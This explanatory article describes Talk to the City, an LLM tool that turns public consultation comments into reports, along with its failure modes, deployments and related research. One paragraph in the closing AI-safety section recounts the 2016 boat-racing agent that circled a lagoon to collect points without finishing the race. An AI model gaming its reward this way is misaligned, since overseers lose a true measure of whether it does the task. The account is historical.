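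The operator still has to decide whose interests the rules should serve. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats this as one of three sources of misalignment, along with badly specified objectives and unequal information. For example, a program that decides which hospital patients a doctor sees first may minimise waiting time when it should protect health. Even if the program has the right objective, doctors may be unable to tell when it makes a mistake. If both problems are solved, managers who want short queues may still disagree with patients who want longer appointments.

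The economics of delegation usually begins with one person who gives the orders, whereas LaCroix focuses on conflict among many such people. LaCroix cites Eckersley's earlier writing on why powerful AI systems might seek control, but the framework comes from economics. Like Eckersley's impossibility theorems, it suggests that engineers cannot settle an AI system's goals once and for all. LaCroix wants institutions in which the people a system affects can keep challenging its goals. If a system affects thousands of people, those institutions would first need a practical way to find out what those people think.

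## How Talk to the City turns many statements into a report

Anders Sandberg, who served as the institute's vice president, recalled in a post that Eckersley thought of Talk to the City while the two were discussing how to use AI "to elicit preferences from large populations". Yasukazu Nishio, a Japanese developer who has run the tool on thousands of public comments, copied the post into some online notes. Sandberg gave no details of what Eckersley had in mind, and the design has changed a good deal since.

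*How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024) explained the problem Talk to the City was meant to solve. An opinion poll can reach thousands of people, but it asks narrow, often leading questions. A focus group lets people explain themselves, but it has to be small because analysts must read everything they say. If an LLM does the reading, an organiser can ask a whole city an open question.

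### From chatbots to quotations

In the 2023 design, the program sorted people's answers into clusters of similar views and gave each cluster a chatbot to speak for it. The AI Objectives Institute hoped to simulate a citizens' assembly, in which residents, usually chosen by lot, meet to discuss a public question. In a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, Colleen McKenzie said the idea was appealing because discussion can bring out the reasons behind the preferences that votes record.

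Suppose a council asks passengers how to improve a bus route, and many of them want later buses. An official could ask the chatbot representing that group whether its members would pay a higher fare for later buses. The chatbot would probably give a sensible answer even if no passenger had mentioned fares, and the official might mistake its guess for a finding. It would also give a single answer on behalf of people who might disagree about the fare.

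In 2023 Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a similar system in which people would chat with a virtual leader for each group. Nishio (2024), in *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio*, found the idea interesting but not very exciting, probably because people aren't used to talking to a cluster that has no character of its own. Turan called the chat interface "just what we know so far" in *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and expected better interfaces to follow.

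The later reports replace the chatbots with short claims arranged by topic, each linked to the words it came from. An official who reads that passengers want later buses can open the claim and see who wrote what, so the council can check the program's work without trusting the LLM. But readers can no longer ask questions, so if they wonder whether a bus at ten would be late enough, they have to go back to the passengers.

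A chatbot may be more useful at the start, when real people can reply. Turan and McKenzie suggested that an LLM could ask participants follow-up questions as they give their views, and the institute was developing a tool for this in 2024. Such a tool could ask passengers about the fare directly, giving the council the passengers' own answers.

### Six comments about a bus

Six invented comments show what happens next. The right-hand column contains the claims that an LLM might extract from them.

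| Passenger | Comment | Extracted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | The last bus leaves at eight, so I can't get home from work. There's no bench at Mill Road either. | Buses should run later in the evening. The Mill Road stop needs a bench. |
| Ben | Please run buses until eleven. | Buses should run until 11 p.m. |
| Carmen | I use a wheelchair and the ramp is often broken. | The wheelchair ramp is often broken. |
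| Dev | My neighbours say nobody would use a late bus. They've never paid for a taxi at midnight. | Nobody would use a late bus. |
| Ella | I've missed two hospital appointments because of late buses. | Late buses make passengers miss hospital appointments. |
| Frank | Don't put the fare up. It's already too much for three stops. | The fare should not rise. The fare is too high for short trips. |

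The program handles these eight claims differently depending on the version. One version, Scatter, draws a map of opinions. Another, Turbo, produces a list of topics, as does the institute's current web application. Nishio, who tried Turbo after using Scatter, noted some surprise that two programs with the same name used completely different algorithms.

### Grouping claims on a map

Nishio explained in *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality* that Scatter needs only a spreadsheet with two columns, one for each comment's ID number and one for its text. Scatter doesn't check that the text contains opinions, and Nishio once ran it on the paragraphs of a book. An LLM reads each comment and returns a list of claims, following a few sample answers in its instructions.

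The program then turns each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In one of Nishio's runs, each list had 3,072 numbers. Claims with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions, and a standard measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a₁b₁* + *a₂b₂* + …) / (|*a*||*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of list *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A result of 1 means two lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

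A simplified embedding might have just two numbers, the first for how much a claim concerns time and the second for how much it concerns money. (The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings.) Asha's claim about later buses might be (0.9, 0.1), Ella's claim (0.8, 0.2) and Frank's first claim (0.1, 0.9). The cosine is 0.99 between Asha's and Ella's claims but only 0.22 between Asha's and Frank's. Asha wants a bus at ten at night and Ella wants the morning bus to arrive on time, but their embeddings are very similar because both claims are mostly about time.

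A method called UMAP next reduces each long list to two coordinates, so that the claims become dots on a screen. It is designed to keep close neighbours together but has to distort some distances, as a flat map distorts the globe. A second method, HDBSCAN, finds crowded areas separated by emptier space, and the user doesn't have to decide in advance how many there are. Scatter runs both methods through a software package called BERTopic.

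To describe a cluster, the program looks for words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere. It gives each word a score, which in the simplest version is the number of times the word appears in the cluster multiplied by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of clusters over the number that contain the word. "Fare" appears twice in one of the three clusters and not in the others, so it scores 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2. A word found in all three would score zero, because ln 1 is zero. An LLM then writes a label and a short commentary for each cluster.

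For the bus route, the result might be "Late buses" with four claims (from Asha, Ben, Dev and Ella), and "Stops and ramps" and "Fares" with two each.

HDBSCAN can leave isolated points out, but standard Scatter reports assign every claim to a cluster. That works well when the opinions form separate groups. Nishio (2024), in *pTTTC2024-11-12*, found that when they don't, unrelated topics get mixed up, and tried keeping only the densest areas. This produced 79 compact clusters containing 739 of 7,574 claims, which left out about 90 per cent of them. Nishio thought the full map was useful for an overview, and the dense clusters for helping an editor find opinions worth a closer look.

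*Should UMAP results be clustered?* (2024), another of Nishio's notes, questions the cluster borders themselves. Opinions often shade gradually into each other, so a program that must assign each one to a single group invents a distinction that the people never made. The LLM then has to explain the invented group, which probably makes its commentary worse.

Some clusters are full of sample answers copied from the LLM's instructions rather than participants' opinions. In *TTTC's "detached island cluster" issue*, Nishio described these clusters as small, dense islands far from the rest of the map. Nishio attributed them to the LLM sometimes repeating a sample when it can't find an opinion in a comment. Each copy has the same embedding, so the copies look like a group of people in perfect agreement. A reader can spot them by opening a few dots and comparing them with the original comments. The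 organiser can fix the problem by adding a sample in which the answer to a comment without an opinion is an empty list.

### Starting from a list of topics

Turbo works in the opposite order and doesn't need embeddings or a map. According to tttc-turbo's *AI Pipeline Engineering Guide #1*, an LLM first proposes topics and subtopics for the whole set of comments. It then extracts the claims and assigns each to a place on that list. Turan and McKenzie described two further steps, in which an LLM merges claims with the same content, keeping the quotes from each, and the program sorts the topics by number of claims.

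The web application also sorts claims into a tree of topics and subtopics. Its public code, the AI Objectives Institute's *tttc-light-js*, uses a file format with columns for an identifying number, a participant's name and a comment. Another organisation, GainForest, has a copy of the code called *deepgov-ndi-tttc* that also accepts timestamped video links, so that readers can watch somebody make the point. A report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to produce. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) put the cost at usually less than $10 for about 100 paragraph-long answers.

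An LLM that has seen all the comments can choose headings that make sense together, and people find a list easier to read than a cloud of dots. But a mistake in the first step affects everything after it. If the LLM proposes "Evening service", "Stops and ramps" and "Fares", Ella's complaint doesn't fit any of them, because nobody else mentioned punctuality. The LLM may well file it under "Evening service".

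Nishio compared Scatter's approach with the KJ method, which the Japanese anthropologist Jiro Kawakita devised for sorting notes. Kawakita objected to choosing headings first and then forcing each note under one of them. He thought people learned little that way because the headings reflected what they already believed. Scatter avoids this problem better than Turbo does. Turbo takes its headings from the comments, but Kawakita's objection applies fully if an organiser suggests themes in the instructions.

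Organisers can also change the number of topics, the length of the quotes and how readily the LLM merges similar claims. Two honest organisers could therefore produce noticeably different reports from the same comments. Turan and McKenzie found no setting that suited everyone. A report with many topics is tedious to read, but if there are too few, the LLM lumps together ideas that only partly overlap.

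### Catching Ella's claim

A council officer who reads only the headings will see four claims about late buses and may conclude that evening service is the main concern. The commentary might add to the confusion by giving hospital appointments as the reason passengers want later buses. The council could then pay for a ten o'clock bus, and Ella would still miss her appointments.

The officer would catch the mistake by opening the claim. Ella's words are about buses that make her miss appointments, and hospitals schedule few appointments at ten at night. Each check takes a few seconds, but a large consultation may have thousands of claims, so officers will probably open the ones that look odd, and Ella's doesn't look odd under a heading like "Late buses". It would be better to open a random sample from each topic, including the topics that look fine.

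The tttc-turbo documentation also describes a planned button that would let any reader mark a claim as inaccurate, in the wrong category or not belonging to the dataset. During development, only the last option worked, and the program hid a claim marked that way the next time somebody opened the report. Unless an organiser reviews the marks, a reader could use the button to hide an opinion they dislike.

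### Why claims are not votes

The bus report has two claims under "Fares" and two under "Stops and ramps", but Frank made both fare claims, while Asha and Carmen each made one of the others. People who write at length tend to produce more claims. When Nishio ran Scatter on comments about AI and copyright, it extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people, or about three each.

A topic's total can also combine opposite opinions. The total for "Late buses" includes both requests for an evening service and the claim that nobody would use one. Merging similar claims can also distort the total. Asha and Ben want nearly the same thing, so the LLM may combine their claims into one with two quotes. If the program counts merged claims, a view that fifty people express in the same words could count once, while a view that five people express in five different ways could count five times.

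Counting people instead of claims would solve part of this, and according to the institute's *Process Card*, a report can show the number of respondents under each topic. The council would then see that "Fares" came from one passenger. It still wouldn't know whether Carmen wants later buses, because she wrote about the ramp and nobody asked her. It also wouldn't know about passengers who never commented, or about one who commented twice under different names. The institute therefore says the tool isn't intended for voting that depends on verified identities. The reports are more useful for finding topics to ask passengers about than for measuring support.

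### Real quotes and misleading summaries

Dev did write "nobody would use a late bus", but he was repeating his neighbours' opinion in order to reject it, and he seems to want the bus as much as Asha and Ben do. If the report shows only those six words, a reader who checks the claim against them will be more confident in the mistake.

The same thing happened in a test on essays about AI. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes how the program credited the researcher Katja Grace with the claim that working on more capable AI is crucial for learning about alignment. Her essay included those words in a list of other people's opinions that it went on to address. Somebody had to open the full essay to discover this. Longer quotes would help. In another project, Turan and McKenzie found that the quotes were often too short to show people's reasoning.

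Merging quotes into one claim can mislead even when each quote is clear. In an early report on workshops about AI in Taiwan, the LLM produced the claim that technology may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital. Its sources included one speaker who asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another who asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients there. A health ministry would welcome fewer trips but might worry about fewer companions. The LLM also turned both speakers' questions into a prediction. Turan and McKenzie advised users to watch for this kind of conflation more than for invented statements, which they had not found in their closest review.

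The report can leave out important details. In interviews with people who had been in prison, one woman described living in an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street. She repaired it over several years, and the owner signed it over to her. The LLM recorded the claim that people need better access to housing, but no version of the report included her story among the supporting quotes. Readers can check the quotes in the report, but they would have to read the interviews to find out what was left out.

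Turan and McKenzie also worried that LLMs, which developers train to avoid giving offence, may soften opinions that participants put harshly. If a passenger wrote that teenagers had turned the evening bus into a zoo and the council should ban them, the LLM might report a concern about comfort, and the council would never learn that somebody had proposed a ban. Turan and McKenzie suggested asking participants to confirm the summaries of their own views, which would catch such softening and would have caught Dev's claim too.

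### Polis and the value of a vote

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American policy institute, lists Talk to the City and Polis, an older open-source tool for large consultations, as platforms that use LLMs to make deliberation possible on a larger scale. But Polis had no LLM when Taiwan's government first used it in 2015, and its basic method doesn't need one. People vote on short statements from the organisers or other participants. Polis stores each person's votes as a list of numbers, with +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a neutral answer. It then groups people with similar lists and shows which statements divide the groups.

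So Polis maps people, while Scatter maps claims. If the council put "Buses should run until 11 p.m." to a vote, Dev would agree, and his position would be clear. Carmen and Frank would also have to take a position or say they had none.

Votes can also reveal agreement between opponents. Nishio described a Polis exercise on same-sex marriage in which 74 per cent agreed that marriage as social recognition is a separate issue from marriage as a matter of tax and benefits. This included 86 per cent of the group that mostly opposed same-sex marriage and 69 per cent of the group that supported it. Nobody could calculate these percentages from free comments, because most people would never have mentioned the distinction.

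Talk to the City has an optional step that tries to fill the gap. An LLM reads the claims on a topic, writes a statement that should split the participants as evenly as possible, and predicts who would agree. Any earlier mistakes can make these predictions wrong. For example, the program put Grace on the wrong side of one statement because of the misread quote.

A weakness of the prototype's method of ranking disagreements is that it can rank a pair of statements nobody gave a view on above a real disagreement. It scores each pair by adding 1 for each person who agrees with one statement and disagrees with the other, 0.5 for each person whose view on either is unknown, and 0 for each person who agrees or disagrees with both. Among six people, a pair nobody gave a view on scores 3, while a pair scores only 2 if two people agree with one statement and disagree with the other and the remaining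 four agree or disagree with both.

Nishio pointed out that when Polis participants can add statements, voters may tire of a long list full of near-duplicates and unclear wording. A vote also doesn't record the voter's reason, so if Ella agreed that the service needed improvement, the council wouldn't hear about the hospital.

The two tools therefore complement each other. The AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, an early product page, describes a report made from Polis data in which readers could filter arguments by their level of consensus. The council could also start with Talk to the City, using it to find the issues in the six comments, and then ask every passenger to vote on them. It would then know why Ella wants a punctual bus and how many others want one.

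## What the use of Talk to the City shows

The bus passengers are invented, but organisers have used Talk to the City with real people since 2023, on subjects ranging from prison to the future of Tokyo. A ministry, a city government and several nonprofits have tried it. It is hard to tell whether it helped any of them make a better decision, because most of the projects weren't tied to a decision, and the institute, its partners or its users wrote most of the accounts.

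### Taiwan's consultations on generative AI

In 2023 Audrey Tang ran a public consultation on generative AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI. The AI Objectives Institute turned the data into a report available in English and Mandarin. Taiwan's digital ministry also held face-to-face workshops on the subject in Taipei and Tainan.

In the conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang told Turan that the ministry was using transcripts of the workshops to align TAIDE, a language model that Taiwan's government funds. The method resembled Anthropic's, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Participants may therefore have influenced how a public AI system behaves, which is rare for a consultation on AI.

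Talk to the City probably had a small part in this. Tang said it could not import the workshop videos, and that people had to do a lot of careful reading and summarising to prepare the transcripts.

The ministry held a larger deliberative assembly on 23 March 2024, which one of its officials mentions in SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024). It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers who together resembled the population. The participants discussed how to keep online information trustworthy. That summer Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that makes online platforms verify their advertisers. But the participants talked in small groups on software from Stanford University, so the law is better evidence for random selection and discussion than for Talk to the City.

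### Recursive Public

The most detailed record comes from Recursive Public, one of ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The institute worked on it with Chatham House, a British think tank, and vTaiwan, a volunteer community that organises online consultations. The name refers to feeding the results of one discussion into the next. In *Collective intelligence and AI governance*, Luciano (2023) reports that Flynn Devine, who worked on the project, argued in a webinar that public participation has to move as fast as the technology.

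*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team recruited 528 people for an international group, 327 for a youth group and 212 for a group in Taiwan. The team had no recruitment budget and relied on social media, newsletters, existing networks and word of mouth. The international group came from 52 countries, but 52 per cent were from the UK, about 65 per cent were men and 52 per cent worked in or around AI.

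Participants agreed on a great deal when the questions were broad. Of 389 statements about priorities for governing AI, 307 reached what the team called firm consensus, or at least 70 per cent agreement. The youth group then considered whether an AI system should answer differently in different countries on subjects such as women's rights, and only 2 of its 51 statements reached firm consensus.

The participants had voted on the statements in Polis, and Talk to the City sorted the statements by meaning into a map of nine clusters, including digital rights, geopolitics and three about the environment. Two of the program's labels were so similar that the analysts replaced them with their own. Devine and colleagues accepted that other analysts could reasonably have interpreted the clusters differently.

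The team's earlier choice of which statements to include affected the map more than the labels did. The team kept only statements with more than five votes on which at least 75 per cent of voters gave the same answer. That removed 139 statements, more than a third of the total, including the ones that divided people most. An official who saw only the map would have thought the participants more united than they were.

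The team sent its results to OpenAI, shared them with the participants and published them. vTaiwan and Chatham House had hoped to present findings to leaders around the time of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. But nobody had agreed to base any decision on the results. Devine and colleagues acknowledged that this departed from vTaiwan's usual process, which leads to Taiwan's parliament. In an interview that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang credited that process with half a dozen laws and regulations, including the rules on Uber.

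OpenAI set up a team in early 2024 to build on the ten projects, which shows that it valued the programme but not that it adopted any of these participants' priorities. The "recursive" part was also unfinished in 2024, when McKenzie said that Talk to the City could summarise large volumes of conversation but did not yet have a loop to help an ongoing discussion develop.

### Heal Michigan

For Heal Michigan, the institute collected a lot of material from very few people. It worked with Silent Cry, a nonprofit, to interview people in Michigan about returning to society after prison. Nishio writes in *Using AI to Give People a Voice* that twelve people took part in July and August 2023, ten of whom had been in prison. Turan put the number of participants at 13. The interviews produced about eight hours of video. The institute's product page describes the participants as activists, so they were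 probably more used to speaking in public than most former prisoners.

The program extracted 529 claims on problems such as housing discrimination, finding work and using unfamiliar technology. Each participant then reviewed the report and marked claims that were wrong, misplaced or unsuitable. In its evaluation, the AI Objectives Institute reported that 4.91 per cent of the claims, about 26, were flagged or removed. After corrections, it had removed 2.84 per cent, or about 15.

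That is a low error rate, and the speakers were the right people to check it. But people reviewing a list of claims will notice a false claim more easily than a missing one. The 4.91 per cent doesn't include omissions, such as the story of the woman who repaired an abandoned house, which never reached the report. The institute also warned that as many as 10 per cent of the extracted opinions in its reports up to May 2024 were redundant or in the wrong place.

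Turan told Tang that people reacted much more strongly to the Michigan report than to Recursive Public, because they could watch someone make each point. A good documentary might have the same effect. Gallagher later talked about continuing the conversation in Ohio and New York, but no Michigan official appears to have changed a policy because of the report.

### From a campaign to a city government

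The largest uses of Talk to the City came from people outside the institute. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without party backing. He learned of the tool in late May from Haruyuki Seki, a Japanese civic technologist, according to Nishio's *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*. By 15 June Anno had published two reports, one on how people were reacting to his candidacy and one on issues before Tokyo's assembly. A newcomer could do this within weeks because the code was free and public.

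Anno also invited people to help write his platform. A copy of his voice answered phone calls, and an avatar broadcast on YouTube around the clock. He won more than 150,000 votes, which Tang called a record for a candidate under forty, but only about 2 per cent of the total. Nobody can tell how many of those votes Talk to the City brought him, because the AI avatar would have attracted attention even if he had learned nothing from the public.

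The governor, Yuriko Koike, won a third term, and her government took up the idea. GovTech Tokyo, which provides the city's digital services, appointed Anno as an adviser in November 2024. His job was to advise on using AI to collect opinions, according to the slides in the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *東京都 知事記者会見* (2024). From 22 November to 13 December the city asked people what they wanted Tokyo to be like in the 2050s. They could reply on X, through an online form, by email or by post.

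On 31 January 2025 Tokyo announced that it had updated its long-term strategy after analysing 27,915 opinions with Talk to the City and other methods, according to Nishio's *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government says this approach, which it calls "Broad Listening", helped it develop the strategy.

This is the strongest case for the tool because a powerful government used it for a real plan, but the account comes from that same government and describes its own openness. A researcher could test that account by comparing drafts of the strategy from before and after the consultation and tracing each change to the comments that might have prompted it. If the changes only reworded goals that officials had already chosen, the consultation had little effect.

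Anno then founded Digital Democracy 2030, a project to build open-source tools for public participation. He told Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, in slides titled *デジタル民主主義2.0に関する取組紹介*, that one of the project's first aims was to develop Talk to the City further and spread it. The project produced Kouchou AI, a version adapted for Japanese public bodies. Anno also suggested in the slides that a link to Japan's national ID system might allow one vote per person. The Japanese developers were therefore considering a more ambitious role for the tool than the institute, which had ruled out using it for identity-checked voting.

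In July 2025 Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament, and his new party, Team Mirai, received more than 1.5 million votes, according to Schneier in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. Nippon TV had also used Talk to the City in an election programme that put live questions to politicians. Politicians and broadcasters evidently find it useful, though they may use it partly to be seen to listen.

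### Advice to Congress from former officials

Departure Dialogues, an American project that began in 2025, was intended for lawmakers. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that works with Congress, invited civil servants and contractors who had recently lost their jobs to explain where federal laws fail in practice. Its partners came from different parts of the political spectrum. Democracy Forward, whose Civil Service Strong initiative took part, described the project as a secure place for candid recommendations.

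Fifty former federal employees volunteered to contribute, so the group may overrepresent people with a strong complaint or a particular reform in mind. One of their main points was that Congress keeps adding requirements but rarely removes any. Vikki Stein, who had worked at the US Agency for International Development for 30 years, described reporting rules that were each reasonable but together took staff away from checking whether programmes worked.

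The POPVOX Foundation published the findings in 2026 with an index of the relevant laws and a guide to its methods. It recommended that congressional committees collect structured advice from officials whenever they renew a programme. The Niskanen Center's *What breaks after passage*, an invitation to a private briefing in a House office building, shows that the organisers had access to Congress. Lawmakers do not yet appear to have changed any law as a result.

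This project has better independent coverage than most of the others, but the coverage gives the institute little credit. Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) mentions that AI helped combine the answers and find patterns, but doesn't name Talk to the City. A small team could also have read fifty people's answers in full, and the organisers' contacts and timing probably mattered more than the software.

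### Who takes part and who decides

Supporters see tools like this as a way to make powerful institutions answer to the public. Konya, Turan and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) that governments and firms are the most powerful systems today and that deliberation can help align them with what people want. Their argument adds a practical method to Eckersley's founding idea. Sifry, Siu and Tang add in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025) that periodic elections no longer make government responsive enough.

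The tool does make answers to open questions much quicker to analyse. One person spending a minute on each of Tokyo's 27,915 opinions would need about 465 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read them all once. Tokyo could pay someone to do that, though it would have struggled to publish its results seven weeks after the consultation closed. A tenants' union with one paid organiser couldn't, so the time saved may matter most to small groups.

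But cheap analysis doesn't correct for who chose to reply. Suppose people who work in or around AI make up 52 per cent of participants, as in Recursive Public's international group, but only 2 per cent of the public. If 90 per cent of them and half of everyone else support a proposal, the consultation would show 71 per cent support, which the pilot defines as a firm consensus. Support among the public would be 51 per cent. Collecting ten times as many comments from the same kinds of people would leave the error unchanged and make the result look more authoritative.

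Devine and colleagues defended their unrepresentative groups by pointing to vTaiwan's practice of bringing together the people affected by an issue, which in the Uber case meant taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and policymakers. This is a sound way to discover problems and arguments, but it doesn't justify reporting percentages as though they described the public. Organisers who want percentages that do describe the public need random selection, as in Taiwan's 2024 assembly, and often have to pay people to attend.

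A consultation can also reach the right people and still give them no influence. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves as well as for the decisions they produce, and that automating them can destroy that value. Someone who speaks at a council meeting knows that the councillors had to sit and listen. If a program sorts the same speech into a cluster, the council may learn as much, but the speaker no longer gets the councillors' attention.

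The paper argues that LLMs should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but welcomed in public debate, where people gather information and form groups. Nearly all the uses of Talk to the City are of the kind the paper welcomes. Tokyo's use comes closest to formal decision-making, although officials still wrote the strategy. The danger there is that a government might cite thousands of AI-sorted comments to avoid a debate in which opponents could reply.

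Tang, who was part of the movement, raised a related problem with Turan. Without a way to find the points on which groups really differ, Tang said, the tool would be "just a glorified focus group". The ministry wanted its own staff to use the tool every day and learn its limits before offering it to the public.

### What experiments have found about AI summaries

Recursive Public provides an example of a summary that should have worried its readers. The team gave the youth group's discussion to Claude, Anthropic's LLM, without using Talk to the City for this step. Claude sorted the statements into three themes and gave totals for each:

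| Theme in the AI summary | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 186 | 13 |

These totals cannot be right. According to the same summary, 207 people disagreed with the single statement that ChatGPT should answer differently on women's rights depending on the country, more than the disagreements listed for all three themes together. Devine and colleagues nevertheless found strong alignment between the AI's summary and the human ones. A summary can describe the main themes well but get its figures wrong, and a reader who trusts the description may not check the figures. Claude also proposed three "possible paths forward", including tiered regulation, and readers could mistake these suggestions for the young people's conclusions.

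Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so an error from 2023 is weak evidence of how accurate a summary would be today. Controlled experiments are more useful because they test whether people recognise their own views in what an LLM writes.

For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained an LLM to write statements that a group with different opinions would accept, on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. People preferred its best statements to the best opinions written by humans more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, so the model's output did depend on what individuals wrote.

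DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, added a round of criticism. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and an LLM drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement and the LLM revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority.

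But the human mediators were other participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. The Habermas Machine's task also differs from Talk to the City's. It writes a statement for a few people who can immediately object to it, whereas Talk to the City sorts the views of hundreds of people who may never see the report.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, comes closer to that situation. They collected opinions on ten public questions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 people judge how well AI summaries represented individual views, how informative and neutral they were, and whether they were fit to guide policy. They then used these judgements to train a model to rate summaries, and compared 18 LLMs. The LLMs persistently underrepresented minority positions. The order of the opinions can also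 affect a model's summary, and LLMs that acted as judges often disagreed with human judges.

The minority problem comes partly from limited space. If a 500-word summary of a thousand comments gives each view space in proportion to its support, a view held by 20 people gets 10 words. Talk to the City has an advantage because it can list a rare claim separately. Readers still have to open that claim, and the experiments didn't test whether busy officials do.

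Another approach is to guarantee some groups a place. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues used an LLM to choose a short list of statements under the rule that any large enough group with a shared view should have a statement that represents it. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 people to qualify. Of 100 people who assessed one such list, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented. A minority of 2 per cent would have no guaranteed place on a list of five, so an organiser looking for rare, serious problems would still need the full list of claims.

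### How much of the work to leave to people

In 2025 the institute responded to concerns about human agency with a "Goldilocks" framework for augmented deliberation, in which AI helps people deliberate without replacing them. The name refers to its aim of using neither too little AI nor too much.

The earlier projects suggest where that might lie. Without AI, small groups rarely have the resources to ask open questions, but the early chatbots could attribute to people things they hadn't said. Heal Michigan struck a better balance by having the LLM do the sorting and letting speakers correct what it had attributed to them. Turan was similarly cautious about the chatbots, telling Tang that they would probably not represent a community accurately but could help researchers find points of disagreement to take to a real town hall.

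People may disagree about the right amount of automation. An official with a deadline will want more than a participant who has been misquoted before. Heal Michigan's solution becomes harder as a consultation grows, because 12 people who gave long interviews are much more likely to check a report than 27,915 who sent in a comment. The organisers could ask a few hundred randomly chosen participants to check their own claims, then publish the error rate. Some mistakes would remain, but readers would know roughly how many.

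### A trial of better decisions

The institute has described plans to compare its reports with those from older text-sorting software, which would show whether LLMs sort comments better. To find out whether the tool improves decisions, researchers would have to study how decision-makers use the reports.

Suppose several hundred councils each collect comments from passengers before redesigning a bus service. Researchers could randomly assign each council a summary by human analysts, a summary from a general-purpose LLM, or a Talk to the City report. The LLM group matters because anyone can now paste comments into a chatbot. If Talk to the City did no better than the LLM summaries, its maps and links to quotations would add little.

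Before the councils saw anything, the researchers would interview a random sample of residents in each area and record the most serious problems, such as hospital appointments missed because of late buses. They would publish this list only after the councils had decided. They could then judge the report by how many of the problems each decision addressed, including those that affected few people, and not only by how many officials liked it. They could also return a year later to see whether fewer people were missing appointments.

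The trial would need to be large. If 40 per cent of councils with an analyst's summary addressed the most serious problem and 60 per cent of those with Talk to the City did, researchers would need about 95 councils in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require about 285 councils in total.

In a cheaper version, 300 officials would each get the same comments in one of the three forms and have an hour to make a recommendation. Residents who didn't know which form an official had used could then rate the recommendations. The institute could run this with a few partners and a modest grant. It would show whether the reports help officials understand what people need, but only the larger trial could show whether officials with budgets and voters to worry about would act on that understanding.

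## Between AI safety and AI ethics

Heal Michigan collected former prisoners' views on housing and work, the kind of project AI ethics researchers tend to support. Yet the institute's first large grant came from the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn. This combination was unusual in 2021, when many researchers in AI safety and AI ethics ignored each other and some were openly hostile.

### How the two communities differed

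AI safety and AI ethics both took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI in practice, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). By 2023 they were "often opposing camps" (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026), and their members argued on Twitter, at conferences and through public bets.

Ethics researchers mostly studied systems that people were already using. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. Others in the field drew on law and sociology, or interviewed the people a system affected.

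Safety researchers were more concerned with systems that might do great harm in the future, and often studied them through small demonstrations. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. This failure was harmless, but a more powerful system trained on a flawed score could be much harder to stop.

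Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that the two fields also explain failures differently. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective function, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents. If a lender's program rejected too many applicants from one district, a safety researcher might try to correct the program's objective, while an ethics researcher might ask why the lender alone got to choose it.

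The two fields also had different funders. Safety research relied heavily on a few rich donors with ties to effective altruism, while ethics researchers more often worked at universities or drew on older foundations. When Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, a year after leaving Google, its backers included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. *Measuring the Machine* counts financial interests and competition among the causes of the divide, but warns against treating them as the whole explanation.

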